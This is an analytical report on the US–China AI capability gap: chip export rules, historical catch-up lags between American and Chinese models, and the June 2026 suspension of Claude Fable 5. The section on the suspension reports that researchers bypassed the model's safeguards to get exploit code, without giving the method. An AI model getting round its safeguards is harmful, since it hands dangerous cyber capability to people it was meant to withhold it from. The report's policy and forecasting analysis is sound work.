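The delays in the last column are longer than the waiting periods because slower research at one stage also holds up later stages. By contrast, postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. These figures come from simulations with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a withdrawal slows the leader only a little if its researchers can keep using the model, and much more if they can't.

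### How much lead is enough

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training.

He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. But American labs seem to lead by about nine months, so his plan needs a larger lead, an agreement with China, or both, and he calls for both. Anthropic's policy paper from May suggests that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

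ChinaTalk is more optimistic about slowing down with the present lead. It expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and expects release delays to preserve or widen the true gap. If so, the United States could regulate its labs without waiting for an agreement with China. The compute calculation supports the first claim for moderate cuts, but cutting compute to a tenth of its present level would eliminate a nine-month lead at the middle value.

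Lifland thinks a few months more or less of lead make little difference, because reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have the United States resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. His disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, so measuring the gap cannot settle it.

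Others oppose giving up any of the lead. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On that estimate, a month is between a ninth and a sixth of the lead. In July 2026, after government checks had delayed the newest American models by several weeks, Sacks wrote that data-centre bans, state regulations and proposals to pre-approve models were ways to lose the race, according to *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (Duncan). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump making a similar argument, that "whoever wins AI wins".

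This argument is stronger against limits on research than against release delays. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that Trump twice cancelled the signing of an order whose draft included a government security review of up to 90 days before a model's release. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. A 90-day review would shorten the public gap by at most three months. If the labs could use their models internally during the review, it would barely shorten the underlying gap, if at all.

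The public gap may still justify some of the concern. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Duncan that the contest is over which country supplies the "digital lifeblood" of the world economy. Anthropic also warns in its share filing that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

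When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that many people want the lead to be as large as possible. If so, no measured lead would be large enough for them to accept the loss from a restriction.

### Whether Chinese labs can use an opening

To gain from an American restriction, a Chinese lab needs chips both to serve the customers who switch to it and to train better models than it otherwise would.

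#### Serving new customers

Moonshot ran short of capacity within days of announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026. It stopped accepting new subscribers to protect service for existing ones, saying that K3 had received "far more love than we expected". Fable 5 was back on sale by then, so K3's popularity probably explains the rush better than the shutdown does. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how, a year earlier, Kimi K2 ran very slowly after its launch and DeepSeek delayed a new model to avoid the same problem.

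Publishing a model's weights partly makes up for its developer's shortage of chips, because companies with more chips can run the model for their own customers. People can then switch to a Chinese model even when its developer has no capacity left. But the developer earns little or nothing from copies that others run, so those users do less to fund its research than its own customers do.

Even when customers switch to paying a Chinese lab directly, it gains less revenue than the American lab loses. Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90% less than American ones, according to AI Central. If all of the $350 million in business that Anthropic might have lost in June had gone to Chinese labs at those prices, they would have received between $35 million and $140 million. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which would be around $10 billion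 a year at July's rates. The extra revenue would have been at most about 1% of that. Revenue lost by American labs also may not go to Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk.

New customers can even slow a lab's research if it has to move chips from training to serving them. A lab with plenty of chips can do both, but Moonshot evidently had few to spare.

#### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies avoided the restriction by renting chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a US rule from October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting out computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing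 time to Chinese customers.

A new rule closes much of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, published it in November. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), its main provisions are:

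- **Data centres:** Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.
- **Threshold:** The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined power. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several sites.
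- **Existing services:** Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- **Chip exports:** Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The Business Times reports that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough chips for small experiments, but not the tens of thousands that a frontier training run needs.

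How much the rule hurts Chinese labs depends on which licences BIS grants. According to Lin, existing operators have until 17 February 2027, and BIS will judge requests case by case. China could press for leniency. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of Brookings warns that Beijing can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

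#### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It released GLM-5.4 instead, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. GLM-5.5 could now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with two to three trillion parameters, so Zhipu's models may fall behind by less than the length of the delay.

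Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A source told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost all access to overseas computing power, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

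These are forecasts from unnamed insiders, and both labs were also struggling with American defences against distillation. Losing access to chips had probably not delayed Zhipu much by November, because the rule had only just taken effect.

A six-month slip at Moonshot would widen the national gap by at most six months, and by less if another Chinese lab released a better model first. For example, eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* reports that DeepSeek postponed its R2 model in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 then took leading places among open models. Chinese labs are now less able to make up for one another's delays because the chip rule affects several of them at once. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Alibaba, like Moonshot, relies heavily on overseas data centres.

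#### Chinese chips as a substitute

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's policy paper cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's individual chips are also much weaker. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform two quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for an Nvidia chip when running models, according to Tom's Hardware.

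Training is harder still, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for weeks. DeepSeek first tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips in 2025, after Chinese authorities urged it to. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

Chinese labs have had more practice since then. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems around its chips, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the switch could eventually make Chinese labs less vulnerable to American restrictions.

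How much rivals can gain from a restriction therefore depends on when it happens. In June 2026 Chinese labs could still rent large numbers of American chips in South-East Asia. Unless BIS grants licences freely, they will have fewer chips to exploit another shutdown in early 2027. If the gap widened after such a shutdown, the chip rule would be at least as likely a cause as the loss of a model to learn from.

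## Find out how fast rivals caught up after earlier releases

Estimates of how much a restriction would hurt each side depend on assumptions about distillation and computing power. A forecaster can check them against earlier releases by counting the months between an American model's release and the first foreign model to match it. Since late 2024, Chinese labs have typically needed six to seven months. But nearly all the American models in that count were on sale the whole time, and the few restricted ones differ too much from one another to show whether a restriction slows rivals down.

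Cases from before 2025 are more useful for learning how rivals copy a model than for estimating how long copying takes now. The models cost far less to build then, and their developers published much more about how they had built them.

### GPT-2, withheld in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user supplies. It published a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave the company time to study the risks of each size before releasing the next.

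By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University replicated the model with no earlier experience of language models. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

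The Brown students published the weights of their GPT-2 copy. A student at the Technical University of Munich also made a copy but kept it private, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. So more groups had caught up than the public could see. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other developers had already released larger models, as its *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges.

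Withholding the weights for nine months therefore gave OpenAI a lead of six months at most. Its rivals had the paper and could afford the computing. Most groups that want to copy a frontier model today have no such paper and can't afford the computing, so this case is a poor guide to how fast rivals would catch up now.

### GPT-3, sold through an API

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, in May 2020. It kept the weights private and sold access through an API. The best account of what followed is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities), which covers GPT-3 and eight similar models.

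Google's DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months. It built Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish the results until December 2021, so anyone relying on public information would have put the lag at 19 months. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first deliberate copy of GPT-3 to succeed, though that success is debatable. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 across 14 benchmarks, the largest gap Cottier would accept as a match. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* argues that OPT-175B and other public copies were much worse than OpenAI's model on a wider range of tasks. OpenAI had probably improved its model in the meantime, which would explain part of the difference.

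#### Chinese and Korean versions

OpenAI didn't offer the GPT-3 API in China. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) lists 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, three of which could count as a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3.

| What counts as a match | Chinese model | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many parameters | PanGu-α, from Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 11 |
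| At least as much computing power in training | Yuan 1.0, from Inspur | October 2021 | 16 |
| Probably better results, in Cottier's view | GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu | August 2022 | 26 |

PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens and about a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3. Ding and Xiao take this as a sign that a shortage of computing power held back some Chinese models.

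South Korea's Naver announced its 204-billion-parameter model, HyperCLOVA, about a year after GPT-3. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* names another rival, AI21 Labs' 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1. According to VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model*, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, saw HyperCLOVA as part of a wider spread of "GPT-3-style" models.

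#### What slowed rivals and what sped them up

The main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train such large models. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on computing for the whole project. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million on computing for its whole project, about an eighth of OpenAI's total, mostly because chips had improved.

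Publicity about GPT-3 helped rivals most. Excitement peaked some time after the GPT-3 paper appeared, when people began posting online what they had done with the API, according to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. He guesses that knowing about the model sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Sponsors who donated computing power and companies that published free training software also helped.

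So the API helped rivals partly by persuading them that such models were worth building, and a company can't undo that by withdrawing the model later. There is some evidence that keeping a model secret from the start does slow rivals. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's for nine. He thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, although he doesn't estimate by how much. This evidence applies much less to a model like Fable 5, which the public has already used.

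### o1 and R1

DeepSeek's R1 is probably the most famous case of a Chinese lab catching up. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train R1, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

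Whether R1 caught up with o1 depends on the test. The scores below all come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| R1, updated version | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0 to 143.4 |
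| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 142.7 to 147.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 143.6 to 147.5 |

R1 beat o1-preview by four points but trailed the full o1 by three, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. DeepSeek's update in May closed most of that gap. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking became the first Chinese model to score higher than o1. This order is unlikely to be a result of rescoring, because R1 and the Qwen model were within half a point of their later scores in Epoch AI's December 2025 data, and both are at least two points away from o1.

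The next table shows how much the lag depends on what counts as a match.

| American model | Rule for a match | First Chinese match | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Close on some benchmarks | R1 | 1 |
| o1-preview | Higher ECI score | R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | ECI score no more than one point lower | R1, updated version | 5.3 |
| o1 | Higher ECI score | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| o1 | Whole 90% interval above o1's score | Kimi K2 Thinking | 10.6 |

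The strictest rule excludes the Qwen model by only 0.02 points, because the lower end of its interval is 142.65 and o1 scored 142.67. That margin is too small to be meaningful, but it shows how easily a change of rule can add three months to the estimated catch-up time.

A Chinese lab took about four months to build a working reasoning model once OpenAI had shown it was possible, but the lag until China had a model as capable as o1 was about seven months. A forecast about matching a full flagship model should use the longer lag.

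### The cases side by side

Every ECI row in the table uses the September 2026 data and counts a match when the follower's score is higher. From o1-mini onwards, the models on sale are the ones that set a record when they came out.

| Leading model | Released | Access | First match | Months | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Full weights withheld for nine months | Several outside groups, some of them American | 6 or less | Replication |
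| GPT-3 | May 2020 | API only | Gopher (Britain) | 7 | Cottier's comparison |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | API only, not offered in China | GLM-130B | 26 | Cottier's judgement |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | On sale | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 | ECI |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | On sale | R1 | 4.3 | ECI |
| o1 | December 2024 | On sale | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 | ECI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | On sale | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 | ECI |
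| o3 | April 2025 | On sale | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 | ECI |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | On sale | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 | ECI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | On sale | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 | ECI |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | On sale | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 | ECI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | On sale | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 | ECI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | On sale | Kimi K3 | 7.1 | ECI |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | On sale | Kimi K3 | 5.3 | ECI |
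| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | On sale | None by 1 September 2026 | Over 5.9 | ECI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Chosen organisations only | None by 1 September 2026 | Over 4.8 | ECI, estimated |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | On sale | None by 1 September 2026 | Over 4.3 | ECI |

"On sale" here means on sale in the countries the company served, which never officially included China.

The 18-month figure for GPT-4 is uncertain. Epoch's December 2025 data give 14 months, using a rule that treats scores within a point as equal. The September data would give 15 months under the same rule.

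#### From cases to a base rate

By September 2026, Chinese labs had matched ten of the record-setting reasoning models, taking between 3.8 and 9.4 months, with an average of 6.5. This is close to the seven-month lag that Epoch calculates by a different method for the period since 2023. If a score within one point also counts as a match, the average falls to 6.0 months.

The average is a little too low, because it leaves out three models that nobody in China had matched yet: GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each unfinished case for as long as it has lasted:

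share still unmatched = product, over all match times so far, of (1 − matches at that time / models still waiting at that time)

The shortest lag was 3.8 months. Fable 5 had been out for less time than that, so the calculation at this point covers the other 12 of the 13 models. China matched one of them, which leaves 11/12, or 92%, unmatched. At 4.3 months China matched one of the remaining 11, which lowers the share to 11/12 × 10/11, or 83%. Repeating the calculation for each later lag gives this table.

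| Months since release | Share matched by a Chinese model |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 10 | 100% |

The median lag by this method is 7.1 months. There is so little data that two lags, both exactly 182 days, raise the share matched from 26% to 47%. The share reaches 100% at ten months only because no completed lag was longer, and a future one easily could be.

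The ten matches also come from only six Chinese releases, so they are not all independent. A single release often passed two American models at once. If Alibaba had published Qwen3-235B-Thinking a month later, the lags for both o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a month longer.

The base rate applies to China, and other countries have been much slower. France's best model in the September data, Mistral Medium 3.5, came out 16 months after o1 and still scored less than a point below it.

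### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest precedent for restricting a leading model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. On the same day, Epoch AI published an essay noting that labs could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or chosen customers, which would make it hard for rivals to keep up by distillation.

OpenAI, another American lab, caught up with Mythos Preview on general capability 16 days after its launch, when GPT-5.5 Pro went on sale. Epoch doesn't list Mythos Preview, but scaling01 estimated that it would score 161. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. Nearly five months after the launch, the best Chinese model in the September data was still almost four points below Mythos Preview's estimated score. These comparisons are approximate because they use one person's estimate for Mythos Preview and Epoch's own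 scores for the other models.

#### Cyberattack skills

It is harder to say when anyone matched Mythos Preview at hacking. The nearest example of catching up that spring involved a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested several models on ten private tasks that required finding and exploiting a real security flaw without help. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which came out the day Mythos Preview launched, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Opus 4.6. Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, beat GLM-5.1, but Lebovic doesn't compare any of these models with Mythos Preview.

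Lebovic's result implies a lag of two months behind Opus 4.6, but other tests imply longer ones. The American and British government institutes both first found a Chinese model at about Opus 4.6's level on cyber tasks in June, four months after Opus 4.6 came out. On the ECI, no Chinese model passed Opus 4.6 until July, more than five months after its release. Lebovic's test is small, with only ten tasks, but developers could not have prepared for it.

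In July the same institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at breaking into simulated networks. China had therefore probably not matched Mythos Preview by then, 100 days after its launch. The result doesn't prove this, because some of the American models tested may have been stronger than Mythos Preview. If the British institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities also applied here, China would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

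However, the match might never appear in public tests if Chinese labs keep reducing their models' offensive cyber abilities before release, as Moonshot reportedly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Restricted leaders compared with widely sold ones

Mythos Preview is less useful as a test of restriction because rivals soon had another model of the same strength to learn from. GPT-5.5 Pro went on sale 16 days later, so Chinese labs lost at most about half a month of learning general skills from a model at that level. Even if they lost all of that time, the effect would be far too small to detect in the date when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview.

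The variation in earlier lags determines how large an effect would have to be to stand out. The ten completed lags have a standard deviation of 1.7 months. If the next case is drawn from the same distribution, its lag has about a 90% chance of being between three and ten months. A Chinese match for Mythos Preview at any time from July 2026 to the end of January 2027 would therefore be within the usual range. The true range is wider because the ten cases overlap.

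In older cases, access to a model didn't consistently determine how fast rivals caught up either. Outsiders copied GPT-2 within six months, although OpenAI was withholding it. China took 18 months to pass GPT-4 on the ECI, although GPT-4 was on sale throughout. Resources explain these lags better than access does. DeepMind had the chips and engineers to beat GPT-3 in seven months without having its weights, while Huawei had the same published paper and stopped training early.

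o3 is a partial exception. Epoch AI's data give 20 December 2024 as the date OpenAI first announced it and 16 April 2025 as its release, so rivals knew about the model for four months before they could use it. China took 9.4 months from the release to pass it, the longest of the ten lags, and more than 13 months from the announcement. If knowing about o3 had been enough for rivals to start catching up, the lag after its release should have been shorter than usual. That fits the view that they needed to use the model. But one of the ten had to be the longest, and the o3 that OpenAI sold in April may have differed from the one it announced in December.

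There is no recorded case of a country losing its leading model for a long time with no domestic rival close behind. Earlier releases can show how fast rivals normally catch up, but the effect of such a restriction has to come from the causal estimates.

### Selection effects

People remember R1 because it caught up surprisingly fast. It matched o1-mini after 4.3 months, the second-shortest lag of the ten, and the lag seems even shorter when R1 is compared with the full o1. Someone who forecasts from memory is therefore likely to underestimate how long the next Chinese match will take.

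Failed attempts are harder to find than successful ones. Rethink Priorities found only two projects that set out to replicate GPT-3. Meta's succeeded, but one by a volunteer group called EleutherAI hadn't. Counting only successful replications would leave out EleutherAI's attempt and make the success rate look like 100%.

Some models that appear to match an earlier release don't. Ding and Xiao explain that China's WuDao 2.0 was a collection of separate models, and that no paper clearly describes the giant model described in news reports. In the summer of 2021, English-language reports called WuDao 2.0 the largest language model ever trained, with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. A table based on those headlines would have shown China overtaking GPT-3 in about a year.

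Developers also choose which results to publish, and this can make the lag look much shorter, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lebovic saw a similar discrepancy with Alibaba's large Qwen 3.5 model, which did well on public benchmarks but very badly on his private tasks.

Secrecy can make rivals seem slower to catch up than they were. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before telling anyone, so a lag based on publication dates would have been too long by that year. Chinese labs may also have had models that matched an American leader before they released them.

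The best protection against most of these errors is to list the leading models first, by a fixed rule, and only then look for the models that matched them. The ECI cases since September 2024 come from such a list, because Epoch AI records every model that set a new high, whether or not anyone has matched it, but the earlier cases do not. Cottier says that he often generalises from a small set of cases in one narrow field, and that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. The lags since late 2024 are a better starting point for a forecast than his study, which is most useful for its account of what slows rivals down.

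## Check the estimate against the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was suspended for a little over 18 days in June 2026. A delay can't set rivals back by more than its own length, so Chinese labs should have lost about 18 days of progress at most. Estimates of Anthropic's own loss range from less than a day to about three days. The underlying gap should therefore have moved by well under a month, too little for any index to detect. The public gap should have dropped on the first day by Fable 5's lead over the next-best American model, then recovered when Fable 5 returned.

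The public gap did change that way. But the distance between American and Chinese models also shrank sharply by mid-July and had grown again by November, and either change is easy to mistake for an effect of the suspension.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

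The government's order reached Anthropic in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and kept selling its other models.

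The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, a Chinese model could already give foreigners the particular help that had worried the government. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in playing down the finding.

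The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners.

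The new filter flags harmless coding requests more often, so Fable 5 was slightly less convenient for programmers after the suspension. Its overall score on the Artificial Analysis index was 60 in both June and July.

### What people expected

The investment bank Jefferies expected Chinese labs to find it harder to catch up. According to AASTOCKS's *Jefferies*, the bank's analysts calculated in mid-June that Fable 5 had widened the capability gap between the US and China from 8% to 13%. They thought the export controls, together with Fable 5's defences against distillation, might slow China's open models. But they put more weight on computing power, because American labs had many more advanced chips and Nvidia was due to start shipping its next generation in the second half of the year.

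Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, thought the order would have little effect. Even if Chinese labs could never use distillation again, he expected only a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs that relied on it.

Most of those who expected China to benefit thought it would gain customers. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, who called the order "a great move for China" and thought it would spread Chinese open models more widely. Paul Triolo expected companies and governments to explore non-American models, including capable Chinese ones and those of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, worried that Zhipu's new model would take the cheaper end of the market while America's flagship was offline.

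Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) went further on 24 June and described the American lead itself as eroding. Its evidence included Chinese distillation of Claude, which Anthropic had reported in February, before the order.

Jefferies and Shah could both have been right, since Chinese labs could win customers in June and still find it harder to match American models in December. Their forecasts need separate tests of capability and demand.

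### The public gap in June

Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1 of its index on 16 June. Fable 5 came first with 60 points, but nobody could use it. The best available model was Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55. The leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, scored 44.

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 the same day. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that the model scored 51, up 11 points from GLM-5.1, which is the same size.

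The table shows the gap over time on this version of the index. The last column includes Fable 5 throughout, because Anthropic still had the model while it was not on sale.

| Date | Best American model on sale | Best Chinese open-weight model | Public gap | Gap counting Fable 5 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, Fable 5 goes on sale | Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, 44 | 16 | 16 |
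| 12 June, after the shutdown | Opus 4.8, 56 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, 44 | 12 | 16 |
| 16 June, GLM-5.2's weights published | Opus 4.8, 56 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 July, Fable 5 returns | Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 | 9 |
| 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's announcement | Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 | 3 |

The public gap fell by 11 points in a week. The shutdown accounts for four of those points and GLM-5.2 for the other seven. The gap widened by four points when Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

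The shutdown made even less difference on Epoch AI's index. ProPakistani reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored one point below Fable 5 at the time.

#### David Sacks's remark

In late June David Sacks said that China now had an open-weight model "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". The Hindustan Times quoted him on 3 July and dated the remark to the previous week, so he almost certainly made it while Fable 5 was offline. "Currently available" would then have excluded the strongest American model.

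Even without Fable 5, GLM-5.2 was comparable to the leading American models only on some kinds of work. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office tasks, it scored 1,524 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,514. It also came second to Fable 5 in a ranking of web development by human votes, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. But it was five points behind Opus 4.8 on the overall Artificial Analysis index, and about six months behind the American frontier in CAISI's tests. In Epoch's September data, the best Chinese model of June was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress, behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which stayed on sale throughout the suspension.

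In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz also judged the model substantially behind the frontier, though probably closer to it than DeepSeek's R1 was in January 2025.

Anthropic still had Fable 5 in its data centres when Sacks made his remark, so the remark is a poor guide to what the two countries could build. Read that way, it would mean that America's lead had disappeared within three weeks of Fable 5's launch. The remark also became less accurate as soon as Fable 5 went back on sale, although no Chinese model had got any worse.

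### From Kimi K3 to November

Until July, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, upset that view. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 at 60 and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. It beat both in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

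Other tests don't support the headline. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder. K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and scaling01 points out that those 35 included no tests of cybersecurity or very long inputs and very little serious mathematics. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. His estimate fits scaling01's estimate of four to five months on Epoch's index much better than it fits the idea that America had lost its lead.

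China stayed close on the Artificial Analysis index for at least another month. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place with 61 points in late July, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reached 60 in August. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. That rank is a poor measure of how far behind K3 was, since a model can drop several places when a few labs release slightly better ones. Artificial Analysis had also replaced some of the tests in the meantime.

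Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggested that the gap had grown from three points to 18 in the four months to late November.

#### How much of the change came from new tests

The November scores come from version 5.0 of the index, which has harder tests and different weights. Raschka (2026), who records the scores in a gallery of AI models, warns that a difference in scores between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. In version 5.0, office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the total. This version no longer includes GDPval-AA, which made up a fifth of version 4.1 and on which K3 had ranked third.

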